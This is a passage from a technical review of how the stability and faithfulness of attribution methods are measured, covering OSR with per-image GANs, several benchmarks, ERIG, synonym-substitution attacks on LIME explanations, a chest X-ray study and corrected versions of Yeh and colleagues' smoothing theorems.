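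To find better neighbours, Kiourti and colleagues train a generative adversarial network (GAN) for every image they test. A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. They use about 1,500 copies of the image under test as the real images, so the generator learns to imitate that image. The generator's training loss also includes two terms for the model's output, one for the logit of the predicted class and one for the label. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray. A test on 1,000 X-rays would need about 50 hours of GAN training for each model.

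Kiourti and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays of patients with Covid-19, patients with pneumonia and healthy people. For each dataset, they trained an accurate model and a poor one, whose training they stopped after one or two passes through the data. The accuracies were 99 and 69 per cent on MNIST, 84 and 57 per cent on CIFAR-10, and 94.5 and 76.5 per cent on the X-rays. They then ranked the attribution methods on both models, once by OSR and once by ordinary sensitivity. For ordinary sensitivity, the neighbours were nearby training images with the same predicted label.

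Ordinary sensitivity ranked the methods differently on the two models. Some of the largest moves were:

| Dataset | Method | Place on the accurate model | Place on the poor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SmoothGrad | 2nd | 1st |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | Last | 4th |
| Chest X-rays | Guided Backpropagation | 3rd | Last |

For every dataset, the OSR ranking of attribution methods was the same on both models. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that OSR measures the attribution method rather than the model. However, SmoothGrad, which ranked second for robustness, had the lowest fidelity.

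### What a matching logit leaves open

A model can give two inputs the same logit for different reasons, as the income-or-savings model does with its two applicants. These applicants meet the OSR condition even at $\delta = 0$, so the metric would count the correct change in the gradient map as instability.

The condition also allows large changes in the model's confidence. In the published examples, $\delta$ is 5. If a two-class model's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.51 because the predicted class's logit drops, the drop is about 4.6, which is within the limit. A rise in a competing class's logit doesn't affect the condition. Changing the logits from (8, 2) to (8, 7.9) lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.998 to 0.52, but $F_y$ remains 8. Comparing the full set of class probabilities would detect both changes.

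The scores also depend on the generator. OSR averages over an unknown distribution of similar inputs, and the GAN is used as a substitute for that distribution. A generator that stays closer to the original image would make methods look more stable and could reorder them, just as a smaller perturbation radius can. The logit loss, as printed, doesn't keep the output close to the original's, because it penalises an image whose logit matches the original's and gives no penalty once the logit has fallen by $\delta$ or more. The paper's plot shows logit differences spread below 5, so either the other loss terms limit the difference or the code differs from the formula. Retraining the GANs with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary.

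Ordinary sensitivity uses real training images without the logit condition, while the other metric uses generated copies of a single image with it. The fixed order could therefore come from the source of the neighbours rather than from the condition. Testing the training images with the condition and the generated copies without it would separate the two effects.

Nor should the order of methods always be the same. Compare the plain gradient with the gradient multiplied by the input for two one-feature models, as $x$ moves from −0.01 to 0.01:

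| Model | Change in the gradient | Change in gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 1 | 0.03 |
| $f(x) = 2x$ | 0 | 0.04 |

The outputs change by only 0.03 and 0.04, so both pairs count as similar even under a strict limit. The gradient is much less stable than the other method for one model and perfectly stable for the second. A metric that ranked the two methods the same way for both models would be wrong for one of the models.

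The constant ranking in the experiments could partly reflect the scale of the maps. The OSR formula doesn't normalise them, so a method that always produces larger numbers than another will tend to rank lower on any model. Repeating the comparison with unit-norm maps would test this without any new GANs.

A condition on the output is still worth adding to ordinary stability tests, preferably a tight limit on the change in class probabilities. It takes one extra run of the model per neighbour, far less than most attribution methods need, and it removes pairs for which the model's confidence clearly changed. It doesn't remove pairs for which the model reaches matching outputs for different reasons, and for those a large change in the attribution map may be correct.

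## Do the metrics agree on which attribution method is fragile?

Metrics can disagree even when they score the same attribution maps. Suppose methods A and B explain a loan model. The table gives each feature's attribution before and after a small perturbation.

| Feature | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Debt | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Years in current job | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
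| Savings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Age of oldest account | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of credit cards | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

| Metric | Method A | Method B | More fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-norm l2 distance | 0.55 | 0.75 | B |
| Spearman correlation | −0.14 | 1 | A |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Top-3 overlap | 1/3 | 1 | A |

Method A keeps income at 10 and reverses the order of the other five features. The distance stays fairly small because income accounts for 77 per cent of the map's squared length. Method B multiplies income's score by ten but keeps the features in the same order, which changes the distance a lot without affecting the Spearman correlation.

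A rejected applicant who receives the three main reasons would call method A fragile, because two of the three have changed. An auditor who wants to know how much of the decision depends on income would call method B fragile, because income's share of the total score jumps from 29 to 80 per cent under B but stays at 50 per cent under A. A caseworker who reads only the main reason would see no change under either method.

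### Six metrics on one benchmark

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attribution methods on images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space). They used three datasets and three network architectures for each kind of data, and scored 50 inputs per combination. Six of their 20 metrics measure stability. They ranked the methods separately by each metric because the raw scores were too skewed to compare.

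The table shows some of the ranks for images, where 1 is the most stable of 17. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. Grad-CAM weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients and enlarges the result to the image's size. Grad-CAM++ changes the weighting. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model, much as LIME does, to estimate SHAP scores.

| Method | Lipschitz constant | Max-sensitivity | Continuity | Relative input stability | Relative output stability | Relative representation stability |
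|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Plain gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14 | 15 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 4 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 17 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Integrated Gradients is the most stable method by two metrics and below average by the other four. The ranks of layer-wise relevance propagation vary even more on the medical scans, where it comes first on the Lipschitz constant, second on max-sensitivity and last on all three relative metrics. On images, all six metrics agree on the order of only 23 of the 136 possible pairs of the 17 methods. Unrelated rankings would agree on about four pairs by chance.

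The published ranks also show which metrics resemble each other. These are the Spearman correlations between the orders in which two metrics place the methods:

| Pair of metrics | Images | Medical scans | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant and max-sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Relative input and relative output stability | 0.995 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Lipschitz constant and relative input stability | −0.04 | −0.21 | 0.42 |
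| Lipschitz constant and continuity | −0.24 | −0.45 | −0.10 |

The six metrics therefore reduce to about three, which measure absolute change, relative change and continuity. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and likewise found that some of the metrics gave highly correlated results.

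Klein and colleagues summarise stability by a method's mean rank over the six metrics, which distorts the average by counting relative stability three times. If each of the three groups of metrics counts once, Expected Gradients stays first on images, but raw attention, which displays the attention weights of a transformer's last block, falls from joint third to eighth.

It is harder to tell what continuity measures. Klein and colleagues describe it as the strongest variation in the explanation between nearly equivalent inputs, and their settings for images use patches of 56 by 56 pixels. Methods with coarse maps take the top five places but also the bottom four, so the ranking can't be explained by patches of this size favouring coarse maps alone.

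### Concentrated maps and relative change

The split between absolute and relative metrics follows how concentrated the maps are, which Klein and colleagues also measured. On images, the five most concentrated methods are layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Guided Backpropagation. These five take places 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 by the Lipschitz constant, but places 11 to 15 by relative input stability, ahead of only LIME and Kernel SHAP.

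A concentrated map has thousands of pixels with scores close to zero, and these pixels can dominate relative stability in its original, feature-by-feature form. If the benchmark's code uses that form, the near-zero scores would explain most of the pattern. Klein and colleagues give a similar explanation for layer-wise relevance propagation, saying that it assigns importance to a very small set of pixels that can change quickly in relative terms.

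The metrics do measure different things here, but few users would want the relative one in this form, because people reading a heatmap don't care whether a negligible score has doubled. A relative metric that divides by the norm of the whole map is more useful, and it can still disagree with the absolute metrics.

### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

Myana and colleagues divide by whole-map norms. They tested their entropy-regularised version of Integrated Gradients, ERIG, on six image networks against SmoothGrad and four other path methods. IDGI divides each step's change in output among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. Blur Integrated Gradients follows a path of progressively blurred images, and Guided Integrated Gradients picks a path through points with low gradients. For each of 100 images they drew 50 random neighbours within an l-infinity radius of 0.1.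 The scores for a ResNet-101 were:

| Method | Max-sensitivity | Lipschitz constant | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 0.0000038 | 1.07 |
| IDGI | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | 18.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 0.0062 | 102 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.0078 | 12.5 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.372 | 0.0166 | 88.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 0.0307 | 30.3 |

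Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant rank the methods in the same order on all six networks, but their agreement is not independent confirmation. On the ResNet-101, every max-sensitivity score is about 22.4 times the corresponding Lipschitz constant, and 22.4 is also the typical l2 length of uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 on a 224 by 224 colour image. The sampled Lipschitz constant there is therefore just max-sensitivity divided by a fixed number, as in the CIFAR-10 results of Huang and colleagues. On the other five networks the ratio is larger but again almost the same for every method, apart from two of ERIG's scores. The near-perfect agreement between the two metrics in the benchmark by Klein and colleagues probably has the same cause.

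Relative input stability ranks the methods differently from max-sensitivity. Blur Integrated Gradients replaces IDGI in second place on all six networks. Integrated Gradients, which is last on every network by max-sensitivity, is last on only two by relative input stability. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings ranges from 0.49 on the ResNet-101 to 0.89 on an EfficientNet.

Of the three metrics, only relative input stability accounts for the size of the maps. On the ResNet-101, ERIG's max-sensitivity is about 8,000 times lower than Integrated Gradients', but its relative input stability score is only 28 times lower. The remaining factor of roughly 280 in ERIG's reported advantage comes from its smaller maps.

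ERIG's maps have small l2 norms because its shares are never negative and add up to 1 at every step, and the recommended setting keeps them close to equal. A total of 1 spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image gives a map with an l2 norm of 0.0026. Integrated Gradients allows large positive and negative scores that cancel in the total, so its maps can have much larger norms for the same change in output.

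ERIG still ranks first on every network by relative input stability, but it leads the next method by a factor of 1.4 to 13, compared with 31 to 200 by max-sensitivity. Myana and colleagues report that its advantage also holds under adversarial perturbations.

They also propose a proxy for stability that needs less computation, because 50 perturbations of 100 images with 200 path steps each require a million passes through the network. The proxy estimates the noise variance within a single attribution map and reports its negative logarithm. In support of the proxy, they say it orders the methods as the stability metrics do, but this holds for the absolute metrics and not for all the relative ones. On MobileNetV4, the network they use to illustrate the order, the proxy ranks Guided Integrated Gradients ahead of Integrated Gradients, while relative input stability ranks them the other way round.

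The noise estimate also depends on scale. If it uses unscaled maps, as the formula suggests, dividing a map by 280 raises the score by 4.9. That is nearly half of ERIG's 10.2 lead over Integrated Gradients on the ResNet-101.

### Text explanations and the success threshold

In studies of text, whether an attack counts as a success can depend on the similarity measure. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, attacked LIME's explanations of a DistilBERT text classifier. The attack replaces words one at a time with words of similar meaning, keeps the predicted class the same, and stops once the similarity between the original and new explanations falls below a threshold. They tried nine similarity measures and four thresholds on tweets averaging 11 words and on descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29. Each combination used 50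 texts.

One of the paper's examples compares a single pair of explanations using every measure. A patient complains of heartburn, and the attack changes "vomit" to "puked" and one "lot" to "lots". "Heartburn" remains by far the most important word, and "puked" ranks third, as "vomit" did. The explanations' similarity is 0.90 by a weighted Jaccard index, 0.69 to 0.75 by rank-biased overlap, 0.50 by Spearman's footrule (which adds up the rank differences without squaring them) and 0.10 by a measure labelled Kendall's tau in the paper.

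As printed in the paper, the formula for that last measure counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. This isn't Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs have reversed their order. If the last of ten words moves to the front, all ten positions differ and the printed measure gives a similarity of 0. Kendall correlation would be 0.6, because 36 of the 45 pairs keep their order. Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall's tau is far too sensitive for this purpose, but their results support that only for the position-matching measure.

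The thresholds also mean different things for different measures. The table compares the success rates at a 50 per cent threshold with the average similarity that each measure would give two random orders of the same 11 words. The parameter $p$ of rank-biased overlap sets how much weight goes to lower ranks.

| Measure | Two random orders | Success, tweets | Success, symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching positions ("Kendall") | 0.09 | 100% | 100% |
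| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | 0.18 | 40% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.7$ | 0.30 | 29% | 20% |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.33 | 83% | 92% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ | 0.62 | 7% | 8% |
| Jaccard index | 1 | 88% | 98% |
| Weighted Jaccard index | 1 | 0% | 2% |

With $p=0.9$, even completely reshuffling a tweet's words would usually leave the similarity above 50 per cent. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that LIME resisted the attack. The Jaccard index ignores order, so it can fall only if the two lists contain different words. Replacing a listed word with a synonym is enough to lower it, even when the synonym takes the old word's rank. Treating each replacement as the same feature as the original would remove this effect.

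Rank-biased overlap with $p=0.5$ turns out to have a simple meaning. It gives half of its weight to the first place, a quarter to the overlap between the top two, and so on. If the leading word stays first, the overlap at depth $i$ is at least $1/i$, so the similarity is at least

$$\sum_{i\ge1} \frac{1}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^i = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

If another word takes first place, the similarity is at most 0.5. No pair of explanations can score between 0.5 and 0.6, so the success rates are identical at thresholds of 50 and 60 per cent. At both thresholds, the success rate is the share of texts in which the attack displaced the most important word, which was 40 per cent for the tweets and 24 per cent for the symptom descriptions. These figures are easier to interpret than the others in the table, and they measure the change that matters to a user who reads only the top word.

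The success rates come from separate attacks, each guided by its own measure. A measure can therefore have a low success rate either because it responds weakly to changes or because it guides the search poorly. Scoring every attacked text with all nine measures would distinguish these two causes.

### A chest X-ray study with three sources of disagreement

How stable a network's explanations appear can also depend on the attribution method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's attribution maps before and after fine-tuning its deeper layers. Unlike the usual stability test, this one changes the model and keeps the input fixed. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after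 fine-tuning.

They used Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, a related method that weights each location separately. Their main score, intersection over union, is the Jaccard index of the regions where a map exceeds 20 per cent of its range. They also report the Pearson correlation between whole maps:

| Network | Region overlap, LayerCAM | Region overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
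|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

By region overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone making a claim about stability needs to name the attribution method, and they want researchers to test at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. They accept that different methods measure different things and so ought to disagree, but reply that a result from one method then can't support a general claim about the network.

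The paper's table supports a broader conclusion than its title states. Ranking the three networks by correlation reverses their order under both attribution methods, so ResNet50V2, which the paper describes as a universal failure, becomes the most stable. Changing the attribution method swaps only the top two networks. The choice of metric therefore matters more here than the choice of attribution method, which is the paper's subject.

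Region overlap may partly measure how much of the image a map covers. Two unrelated maps that each mark 80 per cent of the image have an expected overlap of about 0.67. If a map shrinks from half of the image to a quarter within the same area, the overlap is 0.5 even if its peak stays in place. Elangovan and Ting report that ResNet50V2's Grad-CAM++ maps became much more concentrated during fine-tuning, which could explain some of its low overlap. Calculating the overlap expected by chance from the measured areas would help show how much coverage affects the scores.

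All the differences in region overlap between networks are statistically significant (p < 0.001), so they are unlikely to be due to chance variation between images. However, the tests don't show whether a second DenseNet201, trained separately, would score the same as the first.

### Noise, settings and real differences

LIME and Kernel SHAP take the last two places on five of the six metrics in the image results of Klein and colleagues. This apparent agreement is rare, and it may arise because the metrics are all affected by the same sampling noise. Both methods used only 10 random samples per map. The benchmark divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image has 196 patches, and 10 samples can't determine 196 scores. Two runs on the same image would probably give quite different maps.

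LIME's randomness also affects the text results. Burger and colleagues warn that thresholds near 70 per cent approach LIME's natural variation on some datasets. They attribute the near-perfect success rates of their "Kendall" measure to this variation rather than to the attack.

Perturbation sizes differed within the image benchmark too. On a dataset of retinal scans, the noise for the Lipschitz constant had a standard deviation of 0.0002. Max-sensitivity used uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2, which has a standard deviation nearly 600 times as large. Klein and colleagues adjusted a metric's settings when its scores were almost uniform or barely distinguished the methods. They did this before looking at the rankings, but the procedure still favours settings that make methods look different, and ranks don't show how large the differences are.

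Studies also disagree on whether a ranking carries over to new data. Klein and colleagues find that rankings usually generalise across datasets and architectures of the same kind. Gevaert and colleagues, who tested eight image datasets, find that results on one dataset don't necessarily carry over to another. Max-sensitivity was their only stability metric, so most of their evidence concerns other properties.

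On images, medical scans and point clouds, Integrated Gradients is more stable than the plain gradient by the Lipschitz constant and max-sensitivity, but less stable by all three relative metrics. Random noise would be unlikely to produce the same split on three kinds of data, so this disagreement is more likely to be real. By contrast, in the study by Myana and colleagues, the relative input stability of Integrated Gradients jumps from 21 on one transformer to 134 on another, while its max-sensitivity rises only from 0.47 to 0.66. A few images with very small maps could cause this jump, and medians would show whether they did.

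### Which orderings survive?

Some orderings hold under every metric tested. In the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ is less stable than the plain gradient and Expected Gradients by all six metrics, on images and on medical scans. It is also less stable than three methods based on attention weights, though these ran only on transformers, so their scores come from fewer networks. If the continuity metric is left out, the number of method pairs with the same order under every metric on images rises from 23 to 65. However, in 30 of those 65 pairs the less stable method is LIME or Kernel SHAP, so the order depends on the 10-sample setting.

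The path methods tested by Myana and colleagues have the same partial order under all three metrics on all six networks. ERIG is the most stable, followed by IDGI and Blur Integrated Gradients, then Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients. The order within each pair depends on the metric. Two of the three metrics are almost the same, so the agreement is effectively between one absolute and one relative metric.

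SmoothGrad's place in this order varies. It is more stable than Integrated Gradients on all six networks by max-sensitivity, but on only four by relative input stability. Klein and colleagues found no substantial improvement in stability when they added SmoothGrad to the methods in their benchmark, although Yeh and colleagues had found that it roughly halved max-sensitivity on ImageNet.

Studies also rank Integrated Gradients differently. It was the hardest of three methods to attack in the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues. It had the best max-sensitivity of 17 methods on images in one benchmark, but the worst of six in the study of path methods. The two max-sensitivity results are compatible, because most of the methods that beat it in the path-method study are later modifications designed to reduce its noise.

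## Does a more stable explanation have to be less faithful?

A more stable explanation can also be more faithful, but only up to a point. Averaging attribution maps over noisy copies of an input often makes them better at predicting how the model responds to large changes. Too much averaging pushes them towards a constant map. For very small changes, no average can predict the model's response better than the plain gradient. Studies disagree about the trade-off largely because they define faithfulness differently.

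### How infidelity works

Yeh and colleagues subtract a perturbation $I$ from the input and compare the actual fall in the model's output with the fall that the attribution map predicts:

$$\mathrm{Infidelity}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The predicted fall $I^\top\Phi(x)$ is the sum, over all features, of each feature's score times the amount subtracted from that feature. $\mathbb{E}_I$ averages the squared error over the perturbations the tester chose.

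Take the loan model whose score is the larger of income and savings, and an applicant with income 0.71 and savings 0.70. The gradient map is (1, 0). Suppose the test sets income, savings or both to zero, with equal probability:

| Set to zero | Actual fall | Fall predicted by the gradient | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Savings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

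The infidelity is the mean of the last column, 0.16. The gradient map wrongly implies that the applicant would score zero without an income, because it doesn't account for the savings that would take income's place. If we instead lower one feature at a time by 0.005, the gradient predicts every change exactly and its infidelity is 0.

### The perturbations decide which map is best

For any choice of perturbations, Yeh and colleagues derive the map with the lowest possible infidelity. Their formula combines smoothing with Integrated Gradients, but it simplifies to

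$$\Phi^*(x) = \big(\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]$$

This is a linear regression without an intercept. The perturbations are the inputs to the regression, the changes in the model's output are the values to predict, and the coefficients are the importance scores. Several familiar methods turn out to be special cases:

| Perturbation | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
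|---|---|
| A vanishingly small step in one feature | Plain gradient |
| One feature set to zero | Occlusion of single features |
| Random subsets set to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley values |
| The whole input replaced by a fixed baseline | Any map whose contributions add up to the change in output |

(For occlusion and Shapley values, the optimal scores have to be multiplied by the feature values to give the usual contributions.)

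The Shapley weights favour very small and very large subsets, and the weight on the full set is infinite, which forces the contributions to add up to the total change. For the loan applicant, the Shapley values are 0.36 for income and 0.35 for savings. Dividing them by the feature values gives scores per unit, which can then go into the infidelity formula:

| Map | Scores for income and savings | Infidelity, steps of 0.005 | Infidelity, features set to zero |
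|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.163 |
| Shapley values per unit | (0.51, 0.50) | 0.000006 | 0.082 |
| Best for equally likely removals | (0.34, 0.33) | 0.000007 | 0.054 |

The gradient is the best of the three maps on one test and the worst on the other. Both tests are valid, because they suit different questions. Someone who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help the applicant needs the gradient, but they would need a map based on removals to find out what would happen if the applicant lost their job.

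Too few perturbations can make infidelity nearly meaningless. With a single fixed baseline, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation all have zero infidelity, because their scores add up to the change in output. A map that gives the whole change to one randomly chosen pixel also has zero infidelity.

### Why smoothing can improve both scores

The two-feature function whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows how smoothing can help. Yeh and colleagues point out that at $a = 20$ and $b = 11.9$, where the gradient gives $b$ no importance, raising $b$ to 15.9 raises the function's value from 16 to 18. Averaged over a very large neighbourhood, the gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, so it is much more stable. Its infidelity depends on the size of the step by which the test lowers $a$ or $b$:

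| Step | Infidelity of the gradient | Infidelity of the smoothed map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 4 | About 0 |

A step of 4 crosses several stripes, each with a constant gradient, so the average gradient predicts the step's effect better than the gradient at the starting point does. A step of 0.05 stays within one stripe, where the gradient at the starting point predicts the effect exactly.

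Yeh and colleagues prove two general results about smoothing. Let $\Phi_k$ be the average of the maps $\Phi(z)$ over noisy copies $z$ of the input, with weights $k(x,z)$. Then

$$\mathrm{MaxSens}(\Phi_k, x, r) \le \int \mathrm{MaxSens}(\Phi, z, r)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

When the input moves by some amount, every noisy copy moves with it, so the change in the smoothed map is the average of the changes in the copies' maps. The size of an average is never larger than the average size. (The proof needs weights that depend only on the difference between $z$ and $x$, as SmoothGrad's do.)

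The limit is the average sensitivity around the input, which can be higher than the sensitivity at the input itself, so smoothing improves stability on average but not for every input. For example, with $f(x) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, uniform smoothing noise between −0.2 and 0.2, and a perturbation budget of 0.1, smoothing lowers max-sensitivity from 1 to 0.25 at $x = -0.01$ but raises it from 0 to 0.25 at $x = -0.15$. This happens because smoothing turns the gradient's jump at zero into a slope that extends 0.2 to either side.

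The result on infidelity relies on errors cancelling. For a given perturbation,

$$\text{squared error of the average prediction} = \text{average squared error} - \text{variance of the predictions}$$

where each prediction comes from a different copy's map and the errors are measured against the model's response at $x$. If the copies' maps are about as accurate as the original and disagree with one another, their average is more accurate. If they are systematically wrong about $x$, averaging can't remove the shared error.

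### A condition that needs correcting

Yeh and colleagues express this with two constants. $C_2$ is the share of the copies' squared error that remains after averaging. $C_1$ measures how much the model's own response differs between the input and its copies, relative to the error of the copies' maps. Their theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Infidelity}(\Phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \mathrm{Infidelity}(\Phi, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

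provided that $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. This condition is too weak. At $C_1 = 0.5$, the denominator is −0.41, so the upper limit on infidelity would be negative, but an average of squares can't be negative. The formula works only for $C_1 < 1/4$. The conference version by Yeh and colleagues has the same condition.

The theorem is easy to repair. Let $E$ be the root-mean-square error when the copies' maps predict the response at $x$, and $E_0$ the error when each copy's map predicts the response at that copy. The two sets of responses differ by at most $\sqrt{C_1}\,E$, by the definition of $C_1$. The triangle inequality then gives

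$$E \le E_0 + \sqrt{C_1}\,E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E^2 \le \frac{E_0^2}{(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2}$$

Replacing the theorem's denominator with $(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2$ makes the theorem valid for any $C_1$ below 1 and slightly stronger where it already held. The published proof does not reach this version because it drops a squared term.

The table shows the largest $C_2$ for which each version guarantees that smoothing doesn't raise infidelity above the local average:

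| $C_1$ | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.09 |

Yeh and colleagues don't report $C_1$ or $C_2$ for any of their networks, so the theorem explains how smoothing could reduce infidelity but doesn't predict when it will. The experiments are more useful for predicting this.

### When instability implies an error

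A third result by Yeh and colleagues limits how accurate an unstable map can be. If a perturbation changes the output by almost the same amount at an input and its neighbour, but their maps predict very different changes, at least one of the predictions must be wrong. In the example with alternating gradients, the maps at $b = 11.9$ and $b = 12.1$ predict that raising $b$ by 4 will raise the output by 0 and 4, respectively. The actual rise is 2 at both points, so both predictions are off by 2.

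In the general version, $A$ is the largest average change in the map's predictions within the perturbation budget, and $B$ and $B'$ are the largest average changes in the model's output at the original input and at the input after subtracting $I$. The worst infidelity within the budget is at least

$$\left(\frac{\max(0,\ A - B - B')}{2}\right)^2$$

The published formula omits the maximum with zero, so it fails for very stable maps. For $f(x) = 2x$, the gradient is always 2 and its infidelity is always 0. But with a budget of 0.1, $A = 0$ and $B = B' = 0.2$, so squaring the negative difference gives a supposed minimum of 0.04.

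This result is a reason to distrust a map that changes much more than the model does, but only when the map is used to predict the effect of large perturbations. When the infidelity test uses tiny steps, $A$ shrinks with the steps while $B$ doesn't, and the minimum becomes 0. A gradient can therefore be extremely unstable and still describe the effect of tiny steps perfectly.

The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) claims more broadly that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones, though it acknowledges that the connection may vary with the criterion for faithfulness. The lower limit on infidelity supports only part of this claim, because it can rule out some unstable maps but can't show that a stable map is faithful; a constant map is a counterexample.

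### What smoothing did in the experiments

Yeh and colleagues compared maps with and without SmoothGrad on three datasets. For the MNIST maps that gave scores per unit, the infidelity test replaced the whole image with a noisy black one. For maps multiplied by the input, the test removed square patches.

| Dataset and kind of map | Method | Max-sensitivity, without → with SmoothGrad | Infidelity, without → with SmoothGrad |
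|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, per unit | Gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, per unit | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| MNIST, times input | Gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| MNIST, times input | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10, times input | Gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, times input | Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
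| ImageNet, times input | Gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, times input | Integrated Gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Their conclusion that SmoothGrad improves both scores for every method on every dataset is nearly right. Counting Guided Backpropagation, both scores improve in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and Guided Backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet (0.15) stay the same, and neither score gets worse in any comparison.

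Smoothing lowers infidelity by widely varying amounts. SmoothGrad cuts the gradient's infidelity by 55 per cent for the per-unit maps on MNIST, but the infidelity of Integrated Gradients falls by less than 1 per cent on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results are evidence that smoothing can double stability without harming faithfulness, but weaker evidence that it improves faithfulness.

Normalisation may explain why sensitivity did not change on CIFAR-10. The theorem limits the raw distance between maps, but the experiment scales every map to unit norm. If the maps of the noisy copies have little in common, averaging them shrinks both the resulting map and its changes, and rescaling then restores the original distance between maps.

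The CIFAR-10 infidelity scores also suggest that some of these maps had little faithfulness to lose. The test rescales each map to fit the model's output, so a map with no predictive value shrinks to almost zero, and its infidelity is the mean squared change in the output. The unsmoothed gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all score about 16, which may be close to that maximum, while SHAP scores 5.78 and Square 2.27.

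Square has the lowest infidelity on all three datasets, as expected, because it minimises infidelity for the same patch removals that the test uses. Its stability relative to other methods depends on the dataset. On MNIST, it has the lowest max-sensitivity of the maps multiplied by the input, at 0.24. On ImageNet, it has the highest, at 1.33, although its infidelity is only 0.04. Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad is the most stable method on ImageNet, with a max-sensitivity of 0.41, but its infidelity is nearly four times Square's.

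Sampling noise may account for some of Square's instability on ImageNet. Yeh and colleagues estimated each optimal map from 20,000 random perturbations and grouped the pixels into 2 by 2 blocks to save memory. A 224 by 224 image still has 12,544 blocks, and large overlapping patches make it hard to separate the effects of neighbouring blocks, so two runs on the same image could give noticeably different maps.

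### How much smoothing is too much?

In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues increase the smoothing radius for MNIST gradients from 0.1 to 2.0. Max-sensitivity falls as the radius grows, while infidelity falls at first and then gradually rises. More smoothing therefore makes the explanations both more stable and more faithful until infidelity reaches its minimum, after which they become more stable but less faithful.

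The main experiments use a radius of 0.2. At a radius of 2.0, the noise can change a pixel by twice the full range from black to white. The average then includes many images that hardly resemble the original digit, so the smoothed map describes the network's behaviour on noise.

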